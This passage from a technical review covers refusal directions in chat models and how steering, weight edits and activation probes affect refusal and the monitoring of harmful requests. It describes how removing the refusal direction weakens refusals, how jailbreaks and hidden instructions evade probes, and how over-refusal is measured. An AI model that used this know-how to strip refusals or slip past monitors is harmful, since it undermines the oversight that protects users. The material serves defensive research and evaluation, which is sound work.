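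Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as the strength increased, though the style of the refusals varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing context. Some of the similarity in refusal rates may be a ceiling effect, since directions can't differ much once the model refuses nearly everything, and the directions for missing abilities and information approached that point a little more gradually. Suppressing the safety direction produced a clearer difference, affecting refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests much less than refusals of harmful ones. Consistent with these results, an analysis with SAE features found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few.

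A prompt about weapons and a prompt with missing details differ in much more than the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced these other differences by using 213 matched groups of four prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The model should refuse if the person is fictional, because there is nothing to know, or if the person is real and the number is private. Each of these prompts is paired with a closely worded one that the model should answer. Subtracting the answerable prompt's activation from that of its partner, then averaging over all the groups, gives one direction for lack-of-knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals.

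The researchers compared the two directions in three models, and again after fine-tuning each model to refuse for both reasons. They also trained a probe on each kind of refusal and tested it on the other, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Cosine between the directions | Accuracy of safety probe on knowledge prompts | Accuracy of knowledge probe on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.794 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
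| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.745 | 85.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.750 | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.711 | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 0.699 | 86.3% | 59.5% |

The overlap is far greater than it is between random directions, but that is a weak baseline. The cosine similarities also come from whichever layer gave the highest value.

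Son and colleagues split each of the two directions into a part along the line halfway between them and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no evidence beyond the cosine, because they can be calculated from it. For any two directions of length 1 with cosine c, they are √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), so even perpendicular directions would have a shared part of length 0.71.

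The probes provide separate evidence that the signal shared by the two kinds of refusal is much easier to detect than the difference between them. A probe trained to recognise refusals of either kind beat a version with shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to tell the two kinds apart beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11, though this still shows that the difference is present.

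A probe trained on safety prompts works fairly well on knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge prompts is only slightly better than chance on safety prompts. Knowledge prompts contain invented names and other unverifiable details, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect those details, which would not help with safety prompts. Son and colleagues propose that the models first commit to refusing and specify the reason later, because the activations for the two kinds of refusal diverge sharply only in the last layers.

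Adding either direction generally made the fine-tuned models refuse more of the prompts they had answered. The effect was largest in Llama and smallest in Gemma. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of unit length, and report that the increases were specific to the refusal directions. However, they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the shared direction makes the word "sorry" more likely, so some of the increase could come from replies that apologize but still help.

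The fine-tuned rows also give a little evidence about the effect of later training. The cosines fell by only 0.01 to 0.05, so the two directions stayed about as similar to each other as before. Each direction could still have moved, because these cosines don't compare it with itself before fine-tuning.

The refusal direction seems to work least well when a model refuses only because its instructions require it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions it takes to control refusal before adding more brings little improvement. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests.

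Of the three methods used to extract the directions, only principal component analysis (PCA) failed to give effective control of these refusals in Llama. This is probably because PCA first subtracts the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, which is the refusal direction.

Wang and colleagues tested what they call refusal in general contexts by giving the model a harmless question and an instruction to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. Directions computed from harmful requests also did little to suppress these refusals.

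Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal, but they extracted the directions for the two differently. For safety, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while for general refusal they compared a refusing answer with a cooperative answer to the same harmless question. In Llama, removing the directions found by the second method was ineffective even on harmful requests, although removing a single direction found by the first method works on them. The extraction method may therefore partly explain the difference in geometry. A closer comparison would record activations at the end of the same harmless prompt, with and without the instruction to refuse. The safety direction's failure on instructed refusals doesn't depend on the second method, and it is better evidence that the two behaviours differ inside the model.

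The most robust part of the original finding is that adding the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests makes open chat models from several families refuse more. The vector depends on the prompts, the token position and the kind of refusal used to find it, and other vectors can have much the same effect. It overlaps with the directions for some refusals unrelated to safety but does not control every way a model can decline a request.

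## What the refusal direction could be used for, and the rival for each use

### Making a model refuse more

Some chat models answer harmful requests that their developers want them to refuse. To make such a model refuse, someone with access to its weights could compute the refusal direction from a few dozen prompts, choose a strength, and add the direction every time the model runs. Two other methods have the same aim but ignore the model's internals. One is to tell the model what to refuse in its system prompt, the instructions it reads before each conversation. The other is to fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals.

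To measure the drawbacks of steering, Joad and colleagues counted how many of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts a model refused as they increased the steering strength. The table gives the percentages for Gemma 2 9B with two of their 11 directions, one from general safety refusals and one from incomplete requests.

| Strength | Safety direction: harmful refused | Safety direction: benign refused | Incomplete-request direction: harmful refused | Incomplete-request direction: benign refused |
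|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 25 | 94 | 20 |
| 30 | 97 | 59 | 92 | 38 |
| 60 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 47 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |

Raising the safety direction's strength from 10 to 60 increased the refusal rate by 5 points for harmful prompts and 74 points for benign ones. The other nine directions had similar effects. Computing the directions from up to 128 prompts instead of 32 changed the rates at full strength by at most 4 points, so noise in the vectors doesn't explain the result. Directions built from SAE features did no better. With ten safety features, the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts were 66% and 49% at the lowest of three strengths, 89% and 70% at the middle one, and 100% for both at the highest.

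Steering has this effect because it adds the same vector to every prompt's activation. To a first approximation, a model refuses when the activation's extent along the refusal direction exceeds a threshold t, so adding α to that extent for every prompt is the same as lowering the threshold to t − α. Suppose the extent is normally distributed in both groups of prompts, with harmful prompts averaging one standard deviation above the threshold and benign prompts two below it. The model then refuses 84% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the benign ones. Adding one standard deviation changes these figures to 98% and 16%, and adding two changes them to 99.9% and 50%.

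The order of the prompts along the direction stays the same at every steering strength. If a benign prompt lies further along the direction than a harmful one, the model will start refusing the benign one first. Steering can therefore correct a model that is too lenient overall, but not one that confuses harmful prompts with benign ones. Real models only roughly behave this way, but the approximation fits the similar trade-offs from all 11 directions.

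It is harder to tell whether a little steering helps. Joad and colleagues chose their prompts so that the unsteered model should refuse half of each group. But Gemma's true starting rate on benign prompts was probably below 50%, because it refused only 20–29% of them at a strength of 10, and adding a refusal direction is unlikely to have halved over-refusal. For Llama 3 8B, they did publish rates at zero strength, which were 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for benign ones. With the safety direction at a strength of 1, refusals rose by 14 points on harmful prompts, to 58%, and by 5 points on benign ones, to 31%. At 2.5, the strength used for the main results, the rates were 99% and 100%. The Llama figures suggest that the main results show steering at its worst, but they need some caution because the accuracies printed beside the weaker settings don't follow from these rates.

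*PatchBench* (2026) reports the same problem with strong steering, which it uses as a control method. Steering produced a high refusal rate on harmful prompts but noticeably worse performance on benign ones, even though its strength was tuned to limit the loss of quality.

Joad and colleagues used random vectors and random SAE features as controls, which doesn't show how steering compares with prompting or fine-tuning. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about fine-tuning in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, where they trained three models on ordinary refusals as a baseline for another method. The share of plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 41% to 14% in Mistral 7B, from 29% to 5% in Gemma 7B and from 10% to 5% in Llama 3 8B. Compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, fell by at most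 4 percentage points. That is a much better trade-off than strong steering offers, but it took 10,150 training examples, including 150 from XSTest itself, whereas finding a refusal direction needs 64 prompts. A fair comparison would use the same examples for steering, writing a system prompt and fine-tuning, which none of these experiments does.

The choice of direction mainly affects the style of the refusals. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with a direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's own limitations. In Llama, the corresponding direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds (48%), so the effect doesn't transfer reliably. Son and colleagues also shifted the stated reason between ignorance and safety by adding the part of a direction specific to each reason. The obvious rival is a system prompt line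 on how to word refusals, which would be easy to add to either experiment.

### Reducing over-refusal

Removing the refusal direction should make a model answer more harmless requests, but it also lowers refusal of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined whether over-refusal has its own direction. The researchers put sensitive texts into tasks such as translating a sentence or labelling its sentiment, and counted a refusal as an error if the task itself was harmless. Llama 3.1 8B refused 37% of the benign translation prompts, 28% of the sentiment prompts and 24% of the requests for keywords, but less than 2% of the requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words.

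The model's activations grouped mainly by task. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, was 0.45 for tasks but only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task. The activations for a wrongly refused translation request were therefore close to those for other translation requests, with a small shift that differed from the one for sentiment requests. The best single direction captured 47% of the set of over-refusal directions, compared with 80% for refusals of harmful requests.

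This contrast is clear only in Llama. The corresponding figures were 75% and 79% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 67% and 74% in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions ranged from 0.67 in Llama to 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.10 between a similar pair of directions in Gemma 2 9B. The degree to which over-refusal is separate from other refusals seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompts.

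Maskey and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing over-refusal in Llama. Removing the general refusal direction lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, and refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. A method from their earlier work, which steers differently for each task, lowered over-refusal to 0% and refusal of harmful requests to 30%. The second method did better on both measures, but it still lost more than half of the correct refusals. The samples were small, with 48 over-refusals and 75 correct refusals in the main dataset, and the researchers report single runs.

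*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes a way to limit this damage. The method computes a false-refusal vector v by comparing harmless requests that sound harmful with plainly harmless ones. If r is the ordinary refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the method subtracts the part of v that lies along r:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

It then removes v′ from the model's activations, or edits the weights to the same effect, and leaves r alone. The more v overlaps with r, the shorter v′ is. With a cosine of 0.67 between v and r, v′ keeps 74% of the length of v, but with a cosine of 0.90 it keeps only 44%. The method should therefore have less of v to remove in a model like Gemma 3 4B.

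The rivals are again prompting and fine-tuning. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* includes an experiment with Llama 2's default system prompt, which asks for helpful, safe and unbiased answers. A stronger prompting baseline would tell the model to answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and give examples. Maskey and colleagues mention two fine-tuning methods for over-refusal, POROver and FalseReject, but the two methods they compare both use model internals. Their most immediately useful result may be the refusal rates for each task, which they measured from the model's answers. A developer could use those rates to decide which tasks need more training examples, without computing any direction.

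### Refusing only in chosen categories

Steering would be more useful if it could leave most prompts alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method that first checks what a prompt is about. It uses two vectors. The condition vector c comes from comparing prompts in a category, such as requests for legal advice, with prompts outside it. The behaviour vector v comes from comparing refusing and complying replies to the same instructions. If h is an activation and α the steering strength, the method computes

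h′ = h + f · α · v

where f is 1 if the activation matches the condition and 0 otherwise. To test for a match, the method measures the cosine between h and the part of h that lies along c, which is the same as the cosine between h and c without its sign. (In practice Lee and colleagues also apply a non-linear function to that part.) A match means that the cosine is above a threshold, or below it for some layers. The check happens once, while the model reads the prompt. If it succeeds, the method adds v throughout the reply.

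Users can combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech or legal questions, and can reverse a condition so that the model answers only one kind of request. In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested a single condition, covering harmful prompts in general, on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

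| Model | Unsteered | Steering every prompt | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
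| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

The condition removes nearly all of the over-refusal and keeps most of the gain. For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which had ordinary safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. But the test was easy, because even word counting can separate harmful from harmless prompts like these. The harmful training prompts also probably resembled the test prompts, because a language model wrote them as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound harmful.

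The improvement over plain steering comes from the condition, which is a classifier that reads activations. The natural rival, which needs no refusal direction, is a text classifier that reads the prompt first and returns a fixed refusal if the prompt falls into a forbidden category. Lee and colleagues don't include one in their main experiments.

The results for Danube suggest that steering with the refusal direction can even produce fewer refusals of harmful prompts than returning a fixed refusal whenever the condition fires. Steering every prompt made Danube refuse only 77% of the harmful ones, so the model could still answer a harmful prompt after the condition fired correctly. If the condition fires equally often on prompts Danube would have refused anyway and on prompts it would have answered, the table implies that it fired on about 76% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. Returning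 a fixed refusal each time would then have given refusal rates of roughly 87% and 3%, compared with 70% and 2% for conditional steering.

Lee and colleagues compared conditional steering with a written policy for restricting a model to one category of request, and steering did better in most categories. This may be because each condition vector came from 4,200 labelled prompts, while the written policy was a plain instruction to answer one kind of request and refuse the others. Instructions can fail in some models. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, gives the example of a model that tried to answer a question about trading bitcoin although its system prompt prohibited the topic. The study attributes such failures to a lack of strong safety training, so the prompt may be a stronger rival in models that have had that training.

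Restricting a model to one category worked better when the category was more different in meaning from the rest. Lee and colleagues measured that difference with a separate model that reads only text. This suggests that a text classifier could also easily distinguish those categories, though they didn't test this.

Conditional steering may still be convenient. It reuses activations the model computes anyway, and the researchers say most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce. But the settings don't carry over between models. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr. A text classifier can screen prompts for any model without a new search for settings.

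Later methods select prompts in other ways. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a steering term that stays close to zero on benign activations, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) makes refusal selective by editing weights. *C-ΔΘ* compares its method with ordinary steering, conditional steering and another form of weight editing, but not with a written policy or a text classifier.

### Training for robustness

A model that refuses a plain harmful request may answer it after an attacker rewords it or adds text. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for successful attacks during fine-tuning and train the model to refuse them. The search can take a great deal of compute.

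Yu and colleagues used the refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature, to avoid the search. They first found that successful attacks of four kinds shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations' original component along that direction, the attacks largely stopped working. Removing the direction might therefore imitate an attack with very little compute.

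The training method removes the refusal direction at every layer for a random share of the harmful examples and trains the model to refuse anyway. The remaining harmful examples and all the harmless ones go through ordinary fine-tuning. Because training changes the activations, the method recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs without the direction being removed.

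The main rivals were ordinary refusal training on the same data and three forms of adversarial training. R2D2 searches for attack text, CAT perturbs the vectors for the input words, and LAT perturbs activations. All three need access to the weights, but none uses a finding about how models represent refusal. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four kinds of attack, followed by the rate of compliance with harmless XSTest prompts, both in percent. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

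| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 / 97.2 | 70.9 / 92.4 | 34.8 / 89.2 | 0 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.5 / 96.4 | 41.6 / 88.4 | 26.5 / 88.4 | 2 |
| R2D2 | 12.4 / 90.2 | 27.2 / 80.0 | not available | 2,572 |
| CAT | 9.2 / 96.6 | 27.0 / 83.6 | 12.0 / 87.9 | 22 |
| LAT | 9.0 / 98.0 | not available | not available | 22 |
| Refusal feature removed | 7.8 / 97.6 | 18.4 / 88.4 | 9.2 / 88.7 | 2.5 |

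This is the best evidence that the refusal direction has a practical use. The comparison with ordinary refusal training is especially informative because both methods use the same data and differ only in the removal of the direction. The new method also had the lowest average attack success in all three models without refusing more harmless requests, and it needed about a ninth as many passes as CAT.

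The advantage is sometimes smaller than the averages suggest. On Llama, CAT and LAT were within 1.5 points of the new model, and both did better than it against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of text. Yu and colleagues evaluated another group's LAT model, so its training data and tuning differed. Some GCG attacks still worked on the new model, often by pushing it into another language or unusual slang. The harmless prompts used to compute the direction did not cover these.

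The main comparison also lacks a version that removes a different vector of the same size during training. Yu and colleagues showed that perturbing activations along refusal directions from the last few layers weakens refusal more than nearly all random vectors do. The choice of direction therefore plausibly matters during training, but training with a random vector would test this directly.

### Checking whether fine-tuning has weakened refusal

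Companies often fine-tune a released model, which can weaken its refusals. One could check for this by running harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning and comparing how far the activations extend along the refusal direction. The rival method is to count the refusals to the same prompts.

The internal check could miss weakened refusals, as in the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned, whose representation of refusal hardly changed. It could also raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues had to keep recomputing the refusal direction during training that made their models more robust, so a change in the direction doesn't prove that refusal has weakened.

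Counting refusals measures the behaviour itself. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 5% to 10%, a set of 400 prompts should show about 40 such answers instead of 20, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. The prompts need to include attacks, because ordinary refusal training halved Llama's harmful answers to plain requests but left the average success of attacks unchanged.

An internal measurement could still add information if it showed refusal weakening before the answers changed, or predicted failures on prompts outside the test set. To test this, researchers could fine-tune many copies of a model on different data, check each copy's internals and answers on the same prompts, and see which check better predicts refusals on new prompts. The experiments by Zhao and by Yu had other aims and provide only indirect evidence on this question.

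The refusal direction could also help people misuse open-weight models. Fine-tuning could already weaken refusals, so the question is again how much the direction adds.

| Task | Rival | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing more harmful requests | System prompt, fine-tuning | Joad and colleagues: benign refusals rise with harmful ones. Yu and colleagues: fine-tuning costs little compliance but uses far more data | No fair comparison. Strong steering is a poor control |
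| Reducing over-refusal | System prompt, fine-tuning | Maskey and colleagues: both internal methods lose more than half of correct refusals | No fair comparison. Too costly as tested |
| Refusing in chosen categories | Written policy, text classifier | Lee and colleagues: better than a plain instruction in most categories | Selective, but untested against a classifier |
| Training for robustness | Ordinary adversarial training | Yu and colleagues: fewest successful attacks on average in three models, at low cost | Best-supported use, with a narrow lead on Llama |
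| Checking refusal after fine-tuning | Fixed test prompts | Indirect: refusal can weaken while its representation hardly changes | Use test prompts, including attacks |

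## Detecting harmful requests and false statements

Developers can't rely on a model to refuse every harmful request, so some add a monitor that flags suspicious requests or replies. They can then block a flagged exchange, send it to a more careful classifier or alert a person. A probe used as a monitor only reads activations, so unlike steering, it can't make the model's answers worse. Its usefulness depends on how many harmful requests it misses, how many harmless ones it flags and how much compute it needs.

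### How a probe monitors a model

The first step is to choose a layer, usually by training probes at several layers and comparing them on validation data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, and the probe was less accurate with fewer layers.

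The next choice is which tokens to read. The activation at the last token can contain information about the whole request, and many probes use only that one. Others score every token and then *pool* the scores into a single number. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten consecutive tokens contain a harmful request. If the probe gives those ten a score of 5 and all the others −1, the average is −0.94, and a monitor with a threshold of 0 misses the request. If the monitor instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, the score is 5, and it flags the request. But with a maximum, any stretch of text can cause a false alarm. If one stretch in 100,000 wrongly exceeds the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such stretches.

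*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes monitors that Google DeepMind's researchers built to detect cyberattack requests. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that added up the maximum scores from 20 detectors missed none of them but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a design that passes each activation through a small neural network, learns how much weight to give each token, and takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

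Training then fits the probe to labelled examples. This is harder when the probe monitors a reply as the model writes it, because the probe must score every token but the label covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's training error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Positions where the probe detects no harm then contribute very little to the training error, while confident false alarms are penalised heavily.

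The last step is to set a threshold, normally by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. The share of harmful requests that score above the threshold is the probe's *recall*. Many studies report AUC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the low false-alarm rates required for a public chatbot.

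A probe can flag a request before the reply begins, whereas a monitor that reads the chain of thought can do so only after the model has begun to reason. The comparisons below are with the other main alternatives to probes, text classifiers and prompted models.

### Dense probes and SAE probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent better than an ordinary probe on the full activation (a dense probe). They expected an SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data, reasoning that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

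The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. None of these jailbreaks were in the probes' training data. Other test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

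The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs also seem to have discarded relevant information, because a linear probe trained on their reconstructed activations had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower out of distribution.

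SAEs helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the dense probe's score benefits from a correction that the SAE prompted.

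In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with five standard methods applied to the same model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They used 113 classification datasets on subjects from grammar to newspaper headlines. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. SAE probes were chosen on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe when examples were mislabelled, and also on eight datasets with altered test prompts.

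An SAE can fail on unfamiliar data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English prompts, but only 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French. The feature was active on the English words but not on the French ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets using SAEs, but could also find them without SAEs. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text led them to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct, but ordinary logistic regression picked out such sentences too. Another feature showed that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts often ended with a space. When they ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the results also pointed to punctuation. An SAE may still be quicker if somebody has already trained it and described its features.

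Their experiments also show that a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the other methods 2.2% of the time. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token but the baselines could not, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

Whether a dense probe or an SAE probe performs better can vary by model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested both on datasets left out of training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe had a higher AUC than the SAE probe, 0.91 against 0.84. For Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76% against 68%.

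Smith and Kantamneni compared white-box methods only with other white-box methods. Their results are good evidence about the value of SAEs for classification, but they can't show that classifiers work better on activations than on text.

### Probes and text classifiers on the same examples

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained probes and text classifiers on the same examples for 15 open models. One text classifier weighted words and word pairs by how distinctive they were, and two others used *sentence embeddings*, vectors that a small separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. All the monitors were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, where even the word-based classifier had an AUC of at least 0.96.

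The harder test had 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The table shows median results over the 15 models for monitors trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. The probes read the last token of the user's request. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, received no training on these examples.

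| Monitor | Input | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-based classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | Text | not applicable | 32.1% |

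Activations were clearly more useful than word counts, but barely more useful than embeddings. The probe's one consistent advantage over embeddings was on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's. This difference was clear in all 15 models, but appeared only with the full 2,000 examples of each kind.

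Mishra and colleagues also tested Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on their finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. It compares a prompt's activations with the average harmful and harmless activations at every layer. As published, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the models themselves refused. It caught 44% when it used activations from the last position before the reply, but the researchers found that this position mostly reflects the model's own decision to refuse.

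They showed this with pairs of models, using only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. If the two monitors responded only to the wording, they would rank these prompts the same way, and that ranking couldn't match both models' opposite decisions. The researchers' measure of agreement with each model's own decisions would then be 0. The monitors scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that the reply would begin with a refusal word, which comes directly from the model's decision, scored 0.45.

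A monitor that tracks the model's decision whether to refuse can do better than counting refusals, because it also detects cases where the model nearly refused. But it is less useful as an independent check, since a prompt that gets the model to comply tends to lower the monitor's score too. Part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' phrase search missed. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that the search counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

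In other studies, probes outperform text methods by a wider margin, but those text methods are usually weaker. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes in four models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier based on words. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier's to 0.64. At their default, untuned threshold, the probes also flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts. The study's text classifiers used only words and prompt length, so sentence embeddings might have closed much of the gap.

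*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) compares a probe with 12.6 million parameters to two text classifiers with 7 billion parameters each on BeaverTails, a test of harmful replies. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the probe scored 82.7% and the classifiers scored 84.4% and 86.7%.

### New kinds of attack

Fomin's tests cover a wider range of attacks, including instructions hidden in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. They use 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. The probe had probably learned to recognise some of the datasets, since a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

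The next table shows the percentage of attacks detected in datasets that the probe was not trained on. The probe and the prompted model both used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of prompt | Llama Guard | Prompted Llama | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Instructions hidden in outside text | 27.4 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
| Attacks through an agent's tools | not available | 21.5 | 91.5 |
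| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Llama Guard's training covers harmful conversations, and it was much better than the probe at detecting plain harmful requests. The probe did better on hidden instructions and attacks through tools. But the probe was trained on tens of thousands of labelled attacks, while the prompted model was given no examples. The prompted model's detection rate for hidden instructions also ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings of its prompt, although the wording that reached 93% flagged 19% of the harmless prompts. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, the best usable prompt detected 46% of hidden instructions and the probe detected 68%. A text classifier trained on the same 18 datasets would show how much of this difference comes from the labels.

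McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect a broader category, conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical symptoms. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them mostly on real ones. Averaged over the test sets, the probes ranked conversations about as well as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but not as well as the largest prompted models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%, though the probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation.

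The probe improved when McKenzie and colleagues added as few as 32 examples from the kind of data it would monitor. With more examples, it outperformed the prompted version of Llama 3.3 70B. The prompted model didn't receive those examples, so this result is stronger evidence for collecting them than for using activations.

### Results from Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers compared their probes with prompted versions of Gemini. They used one detection prompt throughout, after trying eight others without a significant improvement. The table shows error rates in percent. The Gemini probe is the design the researchers selected, with the ten-token windows, and the simple probe is the linear one that averages over all tokens. Both use activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

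| Error | Prompted Flash | Prompted Pro | Gemini probe | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
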